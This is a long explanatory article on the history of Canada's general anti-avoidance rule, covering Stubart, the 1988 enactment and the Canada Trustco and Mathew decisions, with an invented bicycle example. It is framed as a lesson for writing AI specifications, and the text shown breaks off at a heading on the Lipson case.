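# Canada's general anti-avoidance rule, from the 1988 enactment to the 2024 amendments, and what it suggests for AI specifications

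## Stubart Investments and the rule Canada enacted in 1988

Canada's general anti-avoidance rule (GAAR) is section 245 of the federal Income Tax Act. It denies a tax saving to a taxpayer who followed the words of the Act but defeated Parliament's purpose in enacting them. Parliament passed the rule in 1988 and rewrote parts of it in 2024. Its history interests people outside tax because people who write other long rulebooks face the same problem. AI companies now publish specifications that set out how their models should behave, and a specification may tell a model to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording.

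An invented example shows what the rule is for. Suppose Parliament wants fewer people to commute by car, so it lets people deduct from their income the price of any bicycle they buy during the year. A woman owns a bicycle worth $1,000. In late December she sells it to her neighbour for $1,000, he sells it back at the same price, and they continue until each has bought it five times. Each then deducts $5,000. No document is false, the money and the bicycle did change hands, and neither neighbour has a profit to report because every sale was at cost, but the sales haven't led anyone to leave a car at home.

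Parliament can respond with a specific rule that denies the deduction to anyone who buys a bicycle from a person they once sold it to. The neighbours then bring in a third household and sell in a circle, so that nobody buys from their own customer, and Parliament has to amend the Act again. A catch-all rule instead has an official or a judge work out why the deduction exists and decide whether these sales defeat that reason. Because it describes no particular trick, it can apply to schemes that nobody had thought of when the drafters wrote the deduction. This creates some uncertainty, because a taxpayer can no longer be sure of the tax on a transaction from the words alone.

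### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

For much of the twentieth century, a Canadian court would probably have let the neighbours keep their money. Canadian judges took their approach to tax from England, and *Legislated Interpretation and Tax Avoidance in Canadian Income Tax Law* (Duff and Alarie, 2018) traces it to an 1869 judgment of Lord Cairns. Under this approach, tax was owed by anyone within the letter of the statute, however great the hardship, and by no one outside it, even if the case seemed to fall within the spirit of the law. The Supreme Court of Canada took the same approach in 1922 because a tax restricts people's enjoyment of their property.

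The best-known application is a case in the 1936 law reports from the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. The Duke of Westminster could not deduct his gardener's wages from his income, but he could deduct certain payments he was bound by deed to make, so he signed a deed promising the gardener regular payments. According to the documents, these were not wages, and the gardener could still claim full pay for any further work. The documents also recorded an expectation that in practice he would accept the promised sum plus whatever brought the total up to his recent earnings. The tax authorities argued that the payments were wages in substance. A majority of the Lords disagreed, holding that the substance of an arrangement is the legal rights and obligations it creates. In a sentence lawyers still quote, Lord Tomlin wrote that "every man is entitled if he can to order his affairs"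 so that he owes less tax.

The one limit was that courts would disregard a sham, meaning a transaction whose documents appear to create legal rights that the parties do not intend to create. The Duke's deed was not a sham because it created real rights, and the bicycle sales are not shams either.

American courts took a different approach at about the same time. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a woman wanted publicly traded shares that her private company held, so she put the company through a reorganization that matched the statutory definition of a tax-free one. The US Supreme Court taxed her as if she had received a dividend, because the transaction lay "outside the plain intent of the statute". American courts developed a business purpose test from that decision, under which a taxpayer can lose a tax benefit if the transaction had no real aim apart from tax.

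Duff and Alarie argue that the English approach also shaped how Canadians wrote tax law. Because judges would not read a provision in light of its purpose, drafters tried to spell out everything. That detail encouraged judges to conclude that Parliament had covered the subject completely and intended nothing beyond the text, so the next gap needed another amendment. By 1969 the Canadian scholar Douglas Sherbaniuk was calling the result "a hopelessly complex, unmanageable labyrinth".

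### The Stubart decision

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Stubart Investments Ltd. v. Minister of National Revenue* (1984) concerned two subsidiaries of one holding company. Grover Cast Stone made concrete products and had substantial losses by 1965. The Act allowed Grover to deduct those losses from its own income in later years, but that is worth little to a company that keeps losing money. Its sister company, Stubart Investments, made food flavourings and had taxable income. The parent arranged for Stubart to sell its business assets to Grover. Grover then appointed Stubart as its agent to keep running the flavourings business and hand over the net income, which Grover's losses would shelter from tax. The lawyers completed every transfer and registration properly.

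The Minister of National Revenue, the government's party in tax disputes, taxed Stubart on the income anyway. Stubart lost before the Tax Appeal Board and in the trial division of the Federal Court, both of which called the arrangement a sham. It lost again in the Federal Court of Appeal, which did not use that word. On June 7, 1984, all five Supreme Court judges who heard the case found for Stubart. They held that the sale was complete and was not a sham, because it was exactly what it appeared to be. An outside buyer had later bought the assets, obviously relying on the sale to Grover being valid. The judges still had to address the government's broadest argument, that a court should disregard a transaction whose only purpose is to save tax.

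Justice Estey, writing for three of the five judges, rejected a strict business purpose test because it could bar taxpayers from "the very activity Parliament wishes to encourage". That concern still matters to the design of any anti-avoidance rule. Parliament uses income tax both to raise money and to induce people to do things they would not otherwise do, and a person who responds to the inducement may have no motive except the tax saving. In the bicycle example, a driver who buys a bicycle only for the deduction, and then rides it to work, is doing what Parliament hoped for. Justice Wilson, with whom Justice Ritchie agreed, reasoned more briefly that Lord Tomlin's principle was too deeply rooted in Canadian tax law for judges to remove it without clear authority from Parliament.

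In place of the test, Estey dropped the old rule of strict construction and adopted what Canadian lawyers call the modern rule. Under it, a court reads the words of an Act in their ordinary sense and entire context, in harmony with the Act's scheme and object and with Parliament's intention. One of his guidelines for tax cases allowed a court to look past a transaction's formal validity where the taxpayer had blatantly adopted procedures to manufacture a loss or a delay and so defeated the "object and spirit" of the provision that gave the benefit. Otherwise, the taxpayer could take the benefit if the Act was clear in context and did not prohibit what the taxpayer had done. Estey hoped that reading the Act this way would slow what he called the "action and reaction endlessly produced" by specific tax measures and the professional advice that followed each of them.

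Other judges applied Stubart at once. In August 1984 the Federal Court of Appeal decided *The Queen v. Frederick G. Vivian* (1984), which concerned people who had set up management companies to receive payment for work they did personally. The trial judge had found that the companies had no real business purpose. The appeal judges held that this was no reason to disregard valid and complete transactions, and they found no sham.

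The Supreme Court itself was moving in the other direction. In *Bronfman Trust* (1987), a trust borrowed money to pay its beneficiary instead of selling investments, then deducted the interest as a cost of earning income. The Court refused the deduction and spoke favourably of judging transactions by "commercial and economic realities". Judges might have built a workable limit on avoidance by themselves, but the government legislated without waiting to see whether they would.

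### From the 1987 proposal to the final text

The Act already contained a limited general provision, an earlier section 245(1), which disallowed deductions for expenses that would unduly or artificially reduce a taxpayer's income. Cassidy (2018) describes older general provisions of this kind as limited and ineffective against sophisticated schemes. Like Duff and Alarie, Cassidy identifies the Court's rejection of a business purpose test in Stubart as the impetus for the new Canadian rule. Estey's guidelines allowed judges to consider purpose, but the government wanted a statute that directed them to do so.

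The government proposed the rule on June 18, 1987, in a White Paper on tax reform. Finance officials wrote that the existing provisions were "inadequate to deal with a number of blatant tax avoidance arrangements", and they borrowed Estey's phrase about action and reaction to explain why more specific rules would not help. Their draft included the business purpose test that the Court had refused to adopt. It also included a step-transaction concept, which allows a court to judge linked steps together and which the House of Lords had been developing since 1981. The officials wrote that the section's purpose was "to counter artificial tax avoidance".

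Tax practitioners objected that that statement was unclear, and they worried that the rule would catch people who used a tax incentive as Parliament intended, which was also Estey's objection to a bare purpose test. The drafters replaced the statement with a further condition, under which the rule would apply only to a transaction that misused the Act's provisions or abused the Act as a whole. Michie (1992), in *Tax avoidance*, a University of British Columbia thesis, treats these changes as partly political and draws on the economic and social setting of the time to explain them.

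Revised proposals followed in December 1987 and draft legislation in April 1988. The final bill came with the Department of Finance Canada's *Explanatory notes to legislation relating to income tax* (1988), issued in June to explain each clause to members of Parliament and taxpayers. Alarie, Bhatia and Duff (2005), in *Symposium on Tax Avoidance After Canada Trustco and Mathew*, quote two passages from these notes that lawyers later argued over. In the first, the department said the aim was to distinguish "between legitimate tax planning and abusive tax avoidance". In the second, it said the Act's provisions apply to "transactions with real economic substance" and not to transactions meant to exploit or frustrate the Act. The rule came into force on September 13, 1988, with exceptions for some arrangements already under way.

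### Section 245 as Parliament enacted it

Subsection 245(1) holds the definitions. A tax benefit is a reduction, avoidance or deferral of tax or of another amount payable under the Act, or an increase in a refund. Deferral counts even if the taxpayer later pays in full. Since 2022 the definition has also covered amounts that can lower tax in a later year. Duff and Alarie report that, to decide whether tax had gone down, the Supreme Court came to compare what the taxpayer did with the arrangement the taxpayer might reasonably have made if the tax benefit had not existed. Where no such arrangement is plausible, they suggest comparing the taxpayer's position with the tax that would have been due had nothing happened. The neighbours who sell the same bicycle back and forth all week have no plausible alternative arrangement, so each neighbour's benefit is the tax on $5,000 of income.

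Under subsection 245(2), once a transaction counts as an avoidance transaction, the Minister or a court recalculates the person's tax "as is reasonable in the circumstances" to remove the tax benefit. The benefit may come from that transaction alone or from a series of transactions that includes it. A series ordinarily means a set of steps planned in advance to reach a given result, with no practical likelihood that any will be left out. Subsection 248(10) of the Act extends the meaning to related transactions completed "in contemplation of" the series.

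Under the purpose test in subsection 245(3), a transaction that yields a tax benefit, alone or as part of a series, is an avoidance transaction unless one may reasonably consider that the taxpayer undertook it "primarily for bona fide purposes other than to obtain the tax benefit". Family and investment reasons count as well as commercial ones. The test is objective, so a judge looks at the circumstances and gives little weight to the taxpayer's stated intention. Revenue Canada's *General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (1988), a circular that the tax department published five weeks after the rule took effect, added that a single step taken mainly to save tax remains an avoidance transaction even if the series around it has good business reasons. It also distinguished business effect from business purpose, because a partnership may really carry on business although its founders formed it mainly to save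 tax.

Up to this point the section is a version of the test that the Supreme Court rejected in 1984. Subsection 245(4) answers Estey's objection. It says the rule does not apply where one may reasonably consider that the transaction "would not result directly or indirectly in a misuse" of the Act's provisions, or in an abuse having regard to the Act read as a whole. In 2005 Parliament replaced this double negative with a positive condition and extended it beyond the Act to regulations and tax treaties, with effect back to 1988. To apply the subsection, judges identify the object, spirit and purpose of a provision, meaning why it exists rather than how it is worded, and then decide whether the transaction defeats that rationale. The neighbours carried out an avoidance transaction that was also abusive. The driver who buys a bicycle for the deduction and rides it to work has also carried out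 an avoidance transaction, because the purpose was tax, but has not abused the provision.

Revenue Canada's examples in the same circular all assume that the main purpose was to save tax. The rule does not apply to an individual who incorporates a business to claim the small business deduction, since nothing in the Act discourages people from incorporating. It does apply to a company that merges with an empty shell solely to end its tax year early, because the Act allows a company to change its usual fiscal period only with the Minister's agreement and the merger gets around that requirement. The rule also applies when the owner of property that has risen in value has a buyer ready to pay cash, but forms a partnership with the buyer instead of selling. The owner puts in the property and elects to defer the gain, and the buyer puts in cash equal to the property's value. The owner then takes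 out all the cash, and so receives the price of the property without formally selling it.

Another of the examples is close to Stubart. A company transfers business property to a related company so that the second company's losses can shelter the income. The same taxpayer owned all the shares of both companies while the losses built up. Revenue Canada thought the rule would not apply, because the Act didn't restrict transfers of property between related companies and some of its provisions expressly let them shift income and losses among themselves. A transfer would be a misuse only if it got around a specific restriction, such as the one on using a company's losses after an outsider acquires control of it. So the rule would very likely not have applied to the transaction in Stubart, the case that prompted it. The government had apparently objected less to Stubart keeping its tax saving than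 to the Court's reasons, which gave officials no general ground for challenging worse schemes.

Subsection 245(5) lists ways to correct the tax once the rule applies. The Minister or a court may allow or disallow a deduction in whole or in part, allocate income or a loss to a different person, recharacterize a payment, or ignore the tax effects of other provisions. The British authorities had tried to recharacterize the Duke's payments as wages and failed. The powers are broad, but subsection 245(2) requires any adjustment to be reasonable and to go no further than denying the benefit.

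The section had no penalty for the same reason. Duff and Alarie note that its purpose was to deny the benefit, not to punish. A taxpayer whose scheme failed owed the tax that would have been due without it, and one whose scheme survived or escaped notice kept the saving. The Act's penalty for false statements made knowingly or through gross negligence could apply in an avoidance case, but Canada did not add a penalty specific to the rule until June 2024.

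The section also contained no economic test. The explanatory notes referred to real economic substance, meaning the real change in a taxpayer's risks, profits and position apart from tax. Jinyan Li, a law professor whose remarks Alarie and colleagues summarize, argued that the drafters had the American doctrine of that name in mind. But they did not put the phrase in the statute, and in 2005 the Supreme Court found no general test of that kind in the rule. The statute also gave judges no guidance on how to read it. Practitioners had persuaded the government to remove the one sentence that might have done so, a declaration of purpose in the 1987 draft. Parliament returned to both subjects in the 2024 amendments.

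### Who applies the rule

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), which assesses tax on behalf of the Minister of National Revenue, first decides whether to apply section 245. When an auditor wants to use the section, the question normally goes to the GAAR Committee, which the CRA chairs and which includes officials from the Departments of Finance and Justice. The CRA's current guidance page, *General anti-avoidance rule (GAAR)*, gives consistency as the reason for the committee. The agency consults it even when the rule is only a fallback argument, unless the committee has already reviewed a similar issue or transaction. The 1988 circular already required head office to review every proposed assessment under the rule. Taxpayers can also ask for an advance ruling before going ahead with a transaction.

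If the CRA denies the benefit, it issues a reassessment, which the taxpayer can appeal to the Tax Court of Canada. The Tax Court judge makes findings of fact, including whether there was a tax benefit and what the transaction's main purpose was. Appeals go to the Federal Court of Appeal and then, in a small number of cases, to the Supreme Court of Canada. The higher courts decide questions of law for themselves but overturn the trial judge's factual findings only for a palpable and overriding error.

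Reassessment and appeal take years. In *Canada Trustco Mortgage Co. v. Canada* (2005), where the Supreme Court of Canada set the three-step test that courts now use, the taxpayer made its purchase in December 1996. The Minister reassessed its 1997 tax year in October 2002, and the Tax Court ruled in 2003, the Federal Court of Appeal in 2004, and the Supreme Court in October 2005. A matching reassessment for 1996 failed because it came after the end of the reassessment period, the time within which the CRA may reopen a return.

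The rule as a whole was also slow to reach the courts. Michie wrote in 1992 that no court had yet considered it, and the first judgment came in 1997. Meanwhile, in disputes over transactions to which the rule did not apply, the Supreme Court went back to the text of the Act. In *Shell Canada* (1999), an oil company that needed US dollars borrowed New Zealand dollars at a high interest rate, converted them, and fixed in advance the rate at which it would buy New Zealand dollars to repay the loan. This gave it larger interest deductions and a capital gain that was only partly taxable. The Court allowed the deductions even though the company's sole reason for borrowing in that currency was tax. Two years later, in *Ludco*, it reasoned that because the Act had so many specific anti-avoidance rules, "courts should not be quick to embellish" its provisions. By the time section 245 came before the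 Supreme Court in 2005, the Court's most recent tax judgments had allowed taxpayers to rely on the Act's wording.

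## Canada Trustco and Mathew set the test and the benefit of the doubt

The Supreme Court of Canada gave its first two judgments on the general anti-avoidance rule on October 19, 2005. The government lost *Canada Trustco*, which concerned a fleet of trailers, and won *Mathew*, which concerned losses on bad mortgages. *The Duke Lives* (Sorensen, 2005) counts more than 20 earlier lower-court decisions on the rule. The Supreme Court began by replacing the method those courts had used.

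### The two stages of OSFC Holdings

That method came from the Federal Court of Appeal's *OSFC Holdings Ltd. v. Canada* (2001), a case about the same mortgages as *Mathew*. An insolvent lender had moved the mortgages into a partnership, along with $52 million of unclaimed losses, and OSFC Holdings had bought 99 percent of the partnership. In deciding whether this was abusive under subsection 245(4), a majority treated misuse of the Act's provisions and abuse of the Act as a whole as separate questions. A judge would first decide whether the taxpayer had misused the provisions that gave the benefit. If not, the judge would look for a general policy in the Act and decide whether the taxpayer had abused it. The majority read the provision on mortgage losses literally and found no misuse, but they found a general policy against trading losses and denied the deduction.

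Judges could look for such a policy outside the Act, in budget speeches, parliamentary debates, commission reports and legal scholarship. Mondaq's *Federal Court of Appeal and GAAR* describes this as arguably the most controversial part of the decision. The court required any policy it used to be "clear and unambiguous", because otherwise Parliament would be handing its lawmaking role to the "subjective judgment of the Court".

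The safeguard helped taxpayers in other cases. thor.ca's *Jabin Investments Limited (Appellant) v. Her Majesty the Queen (Respondent)* describes one in which a bank transferred a company's debt to another company, and the Minister refused the debtor's deductions of $445,037 for 1992 and $545,695 for 1993. The Tax Court found that Parliament's policy in those years was to impose tax consequences when a debt was legally extinguished, and it ruled for the debtor. Cassidy argues that judges also wrongly narrowed the rule in *Canadian Pacific*, later in 2001, by applying the respect for legal form that the Supreme Court had shown in *Shell Canada*. In the trailer case, the Tax Court judge looked for the "clear and unambiguous policy" behind the depreciation rules.

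The Supreme Court declined to follow the two stages, partly because the French version of subsection 245(4) has only one word, *abus*, where the English has two. The judges also could not see how anyone might abuse the Act as a whole without misusing any of its provisions. They wanted a single inquiry, tied to the provisions the taxpayer had relied on, with the rest of the Act as context. They kept the demand for clarity from *OSFC*, but from 2005 the abuse had to be clear, rather than the policy.

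### How the trailer money moved

Canada Trustco Mortgage Company lent money on mortgages and earned large revenues from leasing out equipment. The owner of leased equipment can deduct its cost over several years through capital cost allowance (CCA), the Act's form of depreciation. In 1996 the company wanted a lease of about $100 million. It specified long-lasting assets that were easy to value and left a lease arranger to structure the deal. The officer who recommended the resulting deal wrote that it offered "very attractive returns by generating CCA deductions", which could shelter the company's other leasing income.

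The main payments all took place on December 17, 1996:

1. The Royal Bank lent Canada Trustco $97.4 million. Canada Trustco added its own money and paid $120 million, the market value, to an American company, Transamerica Leasing, for the trailers.
2. Canada Trustco leased the trailers to Maple Assets, an English company that a Royal Bank affiliate managed. Maple subleased them to Transamerica, which had kept possession of them throughout.
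3. Transamerica immediately prepaid all its rent under the sublease. It held back a gain worth 3.35 percent of the trailers' cost, or about $4 million, so the prepayment came to roughly $116 million.
4. Maple deposited an amount equal to the loan with the Royal Bank. The remainder, about $20 million, went into an Ontario government bond, which Maple pledged to Canada Trustco.

The loan money had therefore left the Royal Bank and returned within a day. Maple would pay its rent to Canada Trustco out of the deposit, and Canada Trustco had directed that rent to the bank to pay off the loan. The bank's claim was limited to the rent, so it could not pursue Canada Trustco if the rent failed to arrive.

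Canada Trustco's own money was almost as safe. By the government's figures, the company put in $24.9 million, including $5.9 million in fees. The bond cost $19 million and would be worth $33.5 million in December 2005, when Maple would have an option to buy the trailers. The $33.5 million would repay Canada Trustco and leave it $8.6 million, close to the $8.5 million pre-tax return that the Court recorded. Transamerica's parent had guaranteed its obligations, and the parties could unwind the transactions if circumstances turned against Canada Trustco. Anyone could have bought the same bond for $19 million and collected the same $33.5 million. If Maple took up its option, it is hard to see what Canada Trustco got for the other $5.9 million except the deductions.

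For 1997, Canada Trustco deducted $31,196,700 of depreciation against $51,787,114 of revenue, sheltering about 60 percent of that revenue. Sorensen puts the total it eventually claimed at $98 million. The deductions deferred tax, because an owner who later sells equipment for more than its depreciated value has to add the excess depreciation back to income. The Minister refused the 1997 deduction, at first arguing in part that Canada Trustco had never acquired title to the trailers. The government later dropped that argument and its claim that the transaction was a sham, so its case depended entirely on section 245. It lost in the Tax Court and the Federal Court of Appeal, and then before all nine Supreme Court judges.

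### The three steps and the burden at each

Chief Justice McLachlin and Justice Major, writing for the whole Court, set out three requirements. The government can deny the benefit only if all three are met.

| Step | Requirement | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| Tax benefit | A transaction, or a series that includes it, reduced, avoided or deferred tax | The taxpayer must refute it |
| Avoidance transaction | The taxpayer did not undertake the transaction primarily for a genuine non-tax purpose | The taxpayer must refute it |
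| Abuse | The result defeats the object, spirit or purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on | The Minister must establish it |

At the first two steps, the Minister assumes certain facts and the taxpayer has to disprove them, as in any other tax dispute. The Supreme Court thought this fair because taxpayers know the background to their own transactions. The size of the benefit does not matter at this stage. The Court also widened the statutory rule that extends a series to include related transactions. In *OSFC*, a related transaction counted if the parties knew of the series and took it into account. The Supreme Court required only that the transaction happen "because of" or "in relation to" the series, and held that it could come before or after the series.

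By the time the 2005 appeals reached the Supreme Court, neither side disputed that there had been a tax benefit and an avoidance transaction, so both appeals concerned abuse. At this step the taxpayer has already shown that the transaction complied with the Act's wording, and the judges did not think the taxpayer should also have to prove that it had not violated the Act's spirit. The Minister must therefore identify the provisions' purpose and show that the transaction defeated it. The judges reasoned that the Minister was better placed to make submissions about what Parliament intended.

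The inquiry into abuse has two parts. A court first works out why Parliament enacted the provisions, from their text, context and purpose, which is essentially a question of law. It then decides whether the transaction fits that purpose or frustrates it, which depends on the facts. The Supreme Court described three forms of abuse. A taxpayer may use provisions to reach an outcome they were meant to prevent, a transaction may defeat the reasoning behind the provisions, or an arrangement may get around a provision, such as a specific anti-avoidance rule, in a way that defeats its purpose.

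If it is unclear whether there was abuse, the taxpayer gets the benefit of the doubt. The Court took this from the double negative in subsection 245(4), under which the rule did not apply where one could reasonably consider that there was no misuse or abuse. A judge should therefore start by assuming that a benefit within the plain words of the Act is acceptable, and should find abuse only where the opposite conclusion "cannot be reasonably entertained". On the Court's wording, the taxpayer keeps the benefit even if the judge finds the Minister's account of a provision's purpose more convincing, as long as the judge accepts that a reasonable person could agree with the taxpayer.

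The Court declined to apply Parliament's 2005 rewording, which removed the double negative, to appeals that the parties had already argued. It added in one sentence that the amendment would not have warranted a different approach.

### Why the Court wanted abuse to be clear

One reason was that taxpayers need to be able to plan. Parliament wrote most of the Act as detailed rules with specific consequences. The judges reasoned that if Parliament states exactly what a person must do to obtain a result, it presumably expects people to rely on that. It also wants people to use the tax advantages it creates. Registered Retirement Savings Plans, which reward saving towards retirement, have no business purpose and would achieve nothing if nobody responded to the incentive. The judges repeatedly stressed consistency, predictability and fairness, and concluded that Parliament had meant to stop abusive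 avoidance without sacrificing them.

The judges also reasoned that if they searched the Act for an overarching policy and used it to override particular provisions, they would be making tax policy, a task for which, in their words, "they are not equipped". They found no sign that Parliament had wanted to change the role of judges so much. This was their main objection to the second stage of *OSFC*, and it explains why they required the Minister to base any argument about purpose on specific provisions.

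The judges wrote that the line between legitimate planning and abuse was "far from bright". Mondaq's *The Line Is Far From Bright* noted that they allowed the use of "permissible" outside materials to find a provision's purpose without saying which materials those were. Alarie and colleagues summarize a University of Toronto symposium held a month after the decisions, where Robert Couzin, a tax practitioner, saw a tension in the judgments because a provision that looks clear on its face may look less clear once a judge has studied its context and purpose.

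### The argument about economic cost

In *Canada Trustco*, the government argued that the depreciation rules exist to recognize money that a business spends on assets as it uses them up in earning income. It said Canada Trustco had got its money back, or was certain to, so its cost was "an illusion" and the deduction recognized an expense that did not exist.

The Court rejected this, starting with the text. The depreciation rules refer to "cost", whose settled meaning in tax law is the amount a person pays to acquire something. The context supported that meaning, because where Parliament wanted economic risk to affect cost, it said so expressly. For example, the Act adjusts the cost of an asset when the owner receives government assistance. Parliament had also written special depreciation rules for leased property, which exempted certain kinds of property. The trial judge had found that leasing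 exempt property remained an acceptable way to provide cheaper financing. The Court agreed with the trial judge that, for a sale and leaseback, the purpose of the rules was to allow depreciation on the cost of the assets, in this case $120 million.

The judges were also concerned that if cost meant the amount at risk, as the government argued, two companies that paid the same price for the same trailers could have different costs, depending on how well each had protected itself. A financing company is expected to reduce its risks. The government accepted that an ordinary sale and leaseback was within the purpose of the rules, and the trial judge had found that this one was not different enough to fall outside it.

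Alexandra Brown, one of the government's lawyers in both appeals, told the symposium that the government had asked the Court for a broader test, which would have required every transaction challenged under section 245 to have economic substance. The reference to "real economic substance" in the 1988 explanatory notes supported the request, but the Court read the phrase as referring to transactions that fit the purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on, so it added no separate requirement. A lack of commercial purpose could count as evidence of abuse, and could matter a good deal if the provision was meant only for commercial transactions, but it could not establish abuse by itself. That remained the law until Parliament added an economic substance test to the statute in 2024.

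### Mathew and the sale of $52 million in losses

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Mathew v. Canada* (2005), which lawyers also call *Kaulius*, began with the failure of Standard Trust, a mortgage lender that was insolvent by May 1991. Standard held 17 loans that borrowers had stopped repaying. The loans had cost it about $85 million, and the nine properties securing them were worth about $33 million. Standard had no income from which to deduct the $52 million loss, so its liquidator, Ernst & Young, looked for a way to sell the loss.

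The method depended on subsection 18(13) of the Act. Under this provision, a lender that transfers a mortgage at a loss cannot deduct the loss if, 30 days later, the mortgage belongs to a person or partnership that is not at arm's length from (that is, not independent of) the lender. Instead, the new owner adds the loss to its own cost and can claim it later, when it sells the mortgage to an outsider or writes it down.

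In October 1992 Standard formed a partnership with its own subsidiary and moved the loans into it, keeping a 99 percent interest. The partnership then owned assets worth $33 million, with a cost for tax purposes of $85 million. Standard had been approaching possible buyers since August, and by January 1993 it had contacted 38. In May 1993 it agreed to sell its interest to OSFC Holdings, an unrelated company. Part of the price was a payment of up to $5 million that OSFC would owe only if the partnership realized the losses for tax purposes.

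OSFC had always planned to share the purchase with others. In July 1993 it sold its interest to a second partnership and invited investors to join. The investors included property developers, an investment analyst and nine lawyers from one firm. Under the Act, a partnership's losses pass to its partners in proportion to their shares, and someone who joins before the year ends can claim a full share. By September 30 the first partnership had sold some of the assets and written down the rest, for a loss of more than $52 million. The second partnership passed 99 percent of that loss to the investors.

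According to the judgment, investors paid $110,000 per unit, plus a share of the later payment to Standard, and each unit carried a loss of about $1,048,000. At an illustrative tax rate of 40 percent, that loss would save its owner about $419,000 in tax. Eugene Kaulius, the president of OSFC, contributed $1 for half a unit of a different class and received a loss of about $524,000. Together, the 17 taxpayers in the appeal deducted more than $10 million from their other income in 1993 or 1994.

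They argued that they had followed the Act. Nothing in subsection 18(13) prevented the partnership from later admitting strangers, and the partnership rules did not require partners to have joined before the value fell. Where Parliament wanted to stop people from transferring losses, they said, it had said so expressly.

The Court agreed that the text could be read this way, but found that the purpose ruled it out. Subsection 18(13) preserves a loss because the lender still effectively controls the property after the transfer. That reason no longer applies once strangers own the partnership. The partnership rules let partners share losses freely on the assumption that they are running a business together. These investors had never been partners with Standard, and neither partnership had ever dealt in any property except Standard's old loans. The judges accepted that the investors had paid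 substantial amounts, and that real properties had been valued and then sold or written off, but still found "vacuity and artificiality" in the original relationship between Standard and its partnership. They held that the only reasonable conclusion was that the transactions defeated Parliament's purpose, so the taxpayers did not get the benefit of the doubt.

The Federal Court of Appeal had reached the same result by relying on the general policy against loss trading, as it had in *OSFC*. The Supreme Court accepted that this policy existed but used it only as context for reading the two provisions. The trial judge, Justice Dussault, was bound by *OSFC* but wrote that he preferred the minority view in that case, that subsection 18(13) itself could not have been meant to let strangers trade losses. The Supreme Court endorsed his view.

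### Why the results differed

The taxpayers in both cases wanted a deduction, followed the wording of the Act and took steps to limit their risk. Daniel Sandler, a law professor at the Toronto symposium, classed both cases as trading in tax attributes, which are deductions and losses that are worth more to one taxpayer than to another. Tax motive and low risk therefore do not explain why only one group won.

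The results depended on how the Court described the purpose of each provision. In *Canada Trustco*, it described the purpose as simply allowing depreciation on cost. It is almost impossible for a transaction that obeys the text to defeat a purpose so close to it. In *Mathew*, the Court looked behind the text for the reason for the rule, found it in the lender's continuing control, and compared the transactions with that reason. The same choice would decide the case of the neighbours who sell one bicycle back and forth. Each keeps the $5,000 if the purpose of the deduction is to let people deduct what they pay for bicycles, but loses it if the purpose is to reduce driving.

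The Court had some grounds for treating the provisions differently. "Cost" is a settled legal term, and Parliament had considered leasing in detail and decided which leases to restrict. Losses, by contrast, generally stay with the taxpayer who suffered them, and subsection 18(13) makes little sense except as a rule about connected parties. But the Court also treated Parliament's silence differently in the two cases. In *Canada Trustco*, it reasoned that because other provisions expressly adjusted cost, cost had its ordinary meaning here. In *Mathew*, the taxpayers made a similar argument without success, pointing to other provisions that expressly prohibited the transfer of losses. A taxpayer who reads both judgments cannot be sure how a judge will treat another provision.

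### Criticism and defence of the test

David Duff, a law professor at the same symposium, agreed with the result in *Mathew* but questioned the one in *Canada Trustco*. He argued that the single inquiry contradicts the English text, which mentions both misuse and abuse, and that a transaction with no economic substance could reasonably count as an abuse of the Act as a whole even if it misused no particular provision. His strongest objection concerned the benefit of the doubt, which the Court had derived from the double negative that Parliament had just repealed. Under the new wording, the rule applies if one may reasonably consider that a transaction results in a misuse or abuse. Duff said the government should now win when it is reasonable to think either that there was a misuse or abuse or that there wasn't. The Court had dismissed the amendment without discussing this change.

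Sandler also thought the Court was wrong to make the Minister establish a provision's purpose, because purpose is a question of law, which judges decide for themselves. A party can have a burden to prove facts, but it is odd to speak of proving what a statute means. He proposed that judges adopt the most reasonable account of a provision's purpose, without requiring it to be clear. He also doubted that the Minister knows more than the taxpayer about what Parliament intended.

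Jinyan Li wanted judges to presume that a transaction without economic substance defeats the Act's purpose, unless the Act clearly supports it. She compared the 2005 cases with two American ones. In *Long-Term Capital Holdings*, which like *Mathew* involved losses in a partnership, a US court disregarded the transactions after finding that no prudent investor would have bought in without the tax losses. In *Frank Lyon*, the US Supreme Court accepted the sale and leaseback of a building because regulations prevented the occupant from owning it and the rent was at market rate. Li thought this transaction had more substance than Canada Trustco's. Her comparison suggests that judges can apply an economic substance test to leases without striking all of them down, which partly answers the Supreme Court of Canada's concern about unpredictable results.

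Al Meghji, who had argued the case for Canada Trustco, defended the outcome. He said that the government had never explained how an economic substance requirement would work, and that officials would use it only against transactions they already disliked for other reasons. He argued that the Act mostly taxes legal relationships, so an employee and an independent contractor may do much the same work but pay tax under quite different rules. In his view, people should be able to read the Act and assume that its words express Parliament's choices, so a government that wants to set those words aside should have to explain why. Sorensen, also a practitioner, welcomed the Court's support for certainty and its refusal to make fiscal policy.

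Business groups still made this argument when the government proposed to strengthen the rule. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2023) told the Department of Finance that section 245 was for clear abuse, not for cases "where reasonable people could differ", and that it should not become a "smell test". The objection has force against a judge who applies the rule simply because they dislike a transaction, but less against Sandler's proposal, which would still require the judge to find a purpose in the Act and give reasons for it.

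Brown expected the judgments to make some assessments easier to defend but to narrow the range of cases the government could win, since it now had to connect every argument to the purpose of a particular provision. Wayne Adams, who chaired the GAAR Committee, listed five kinds of scheme that the CRA had challenged without success in the rule's early years, including loans in weak currencies and debts transferred to friendly parties. Parliament had amended the Act after each defeat, and Adams expected officials to recommend another amendment for leases like Canada Trustco's, which would continue the cycle of specific measures and responses that the government had enacted section 245 to escape.

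The decisions also made the trial more important. The Court treated abuse as a finding of fact once the Tax Court judge has interpreted the provisions correctly, so a higher court will rarely overturn it. Sharon Gulliver, who headed the CRA's section for these cases, said auditors would need to collect documents to counter a taxpayer's oral evidence about why a transaction took place. Meghji told practitioners that the main lesson was "God help you if you lose at the Tax Court." The CRA still has the burden of establishing abuse, and most disputes under the rule are won or lost at that step, according to TaxPage (2026), a Canadian law firm's site.

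## Lipson divides the Supreme Court over which provision's purpose counts

Under the test from *Canada Trustco*, a judge decides whether a transaction defeats the purpose of the provisions the taxpayer relied on. Taxpayers often rely on several provisions at once, and a transaction can fit the purpose of one but defeat the purpose of another. This problem divided the Supreme Court of Canada in *Lipson v. Canada*, a case about a married couple's mortgage. On January 8, 2009, four of the seven judges found for the government. The other three would have found for the taxpayers, though Justice Rothstein's reason differed from that of Justices Binnie and Deschamps.

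### The lawyer who paid for his house with capital

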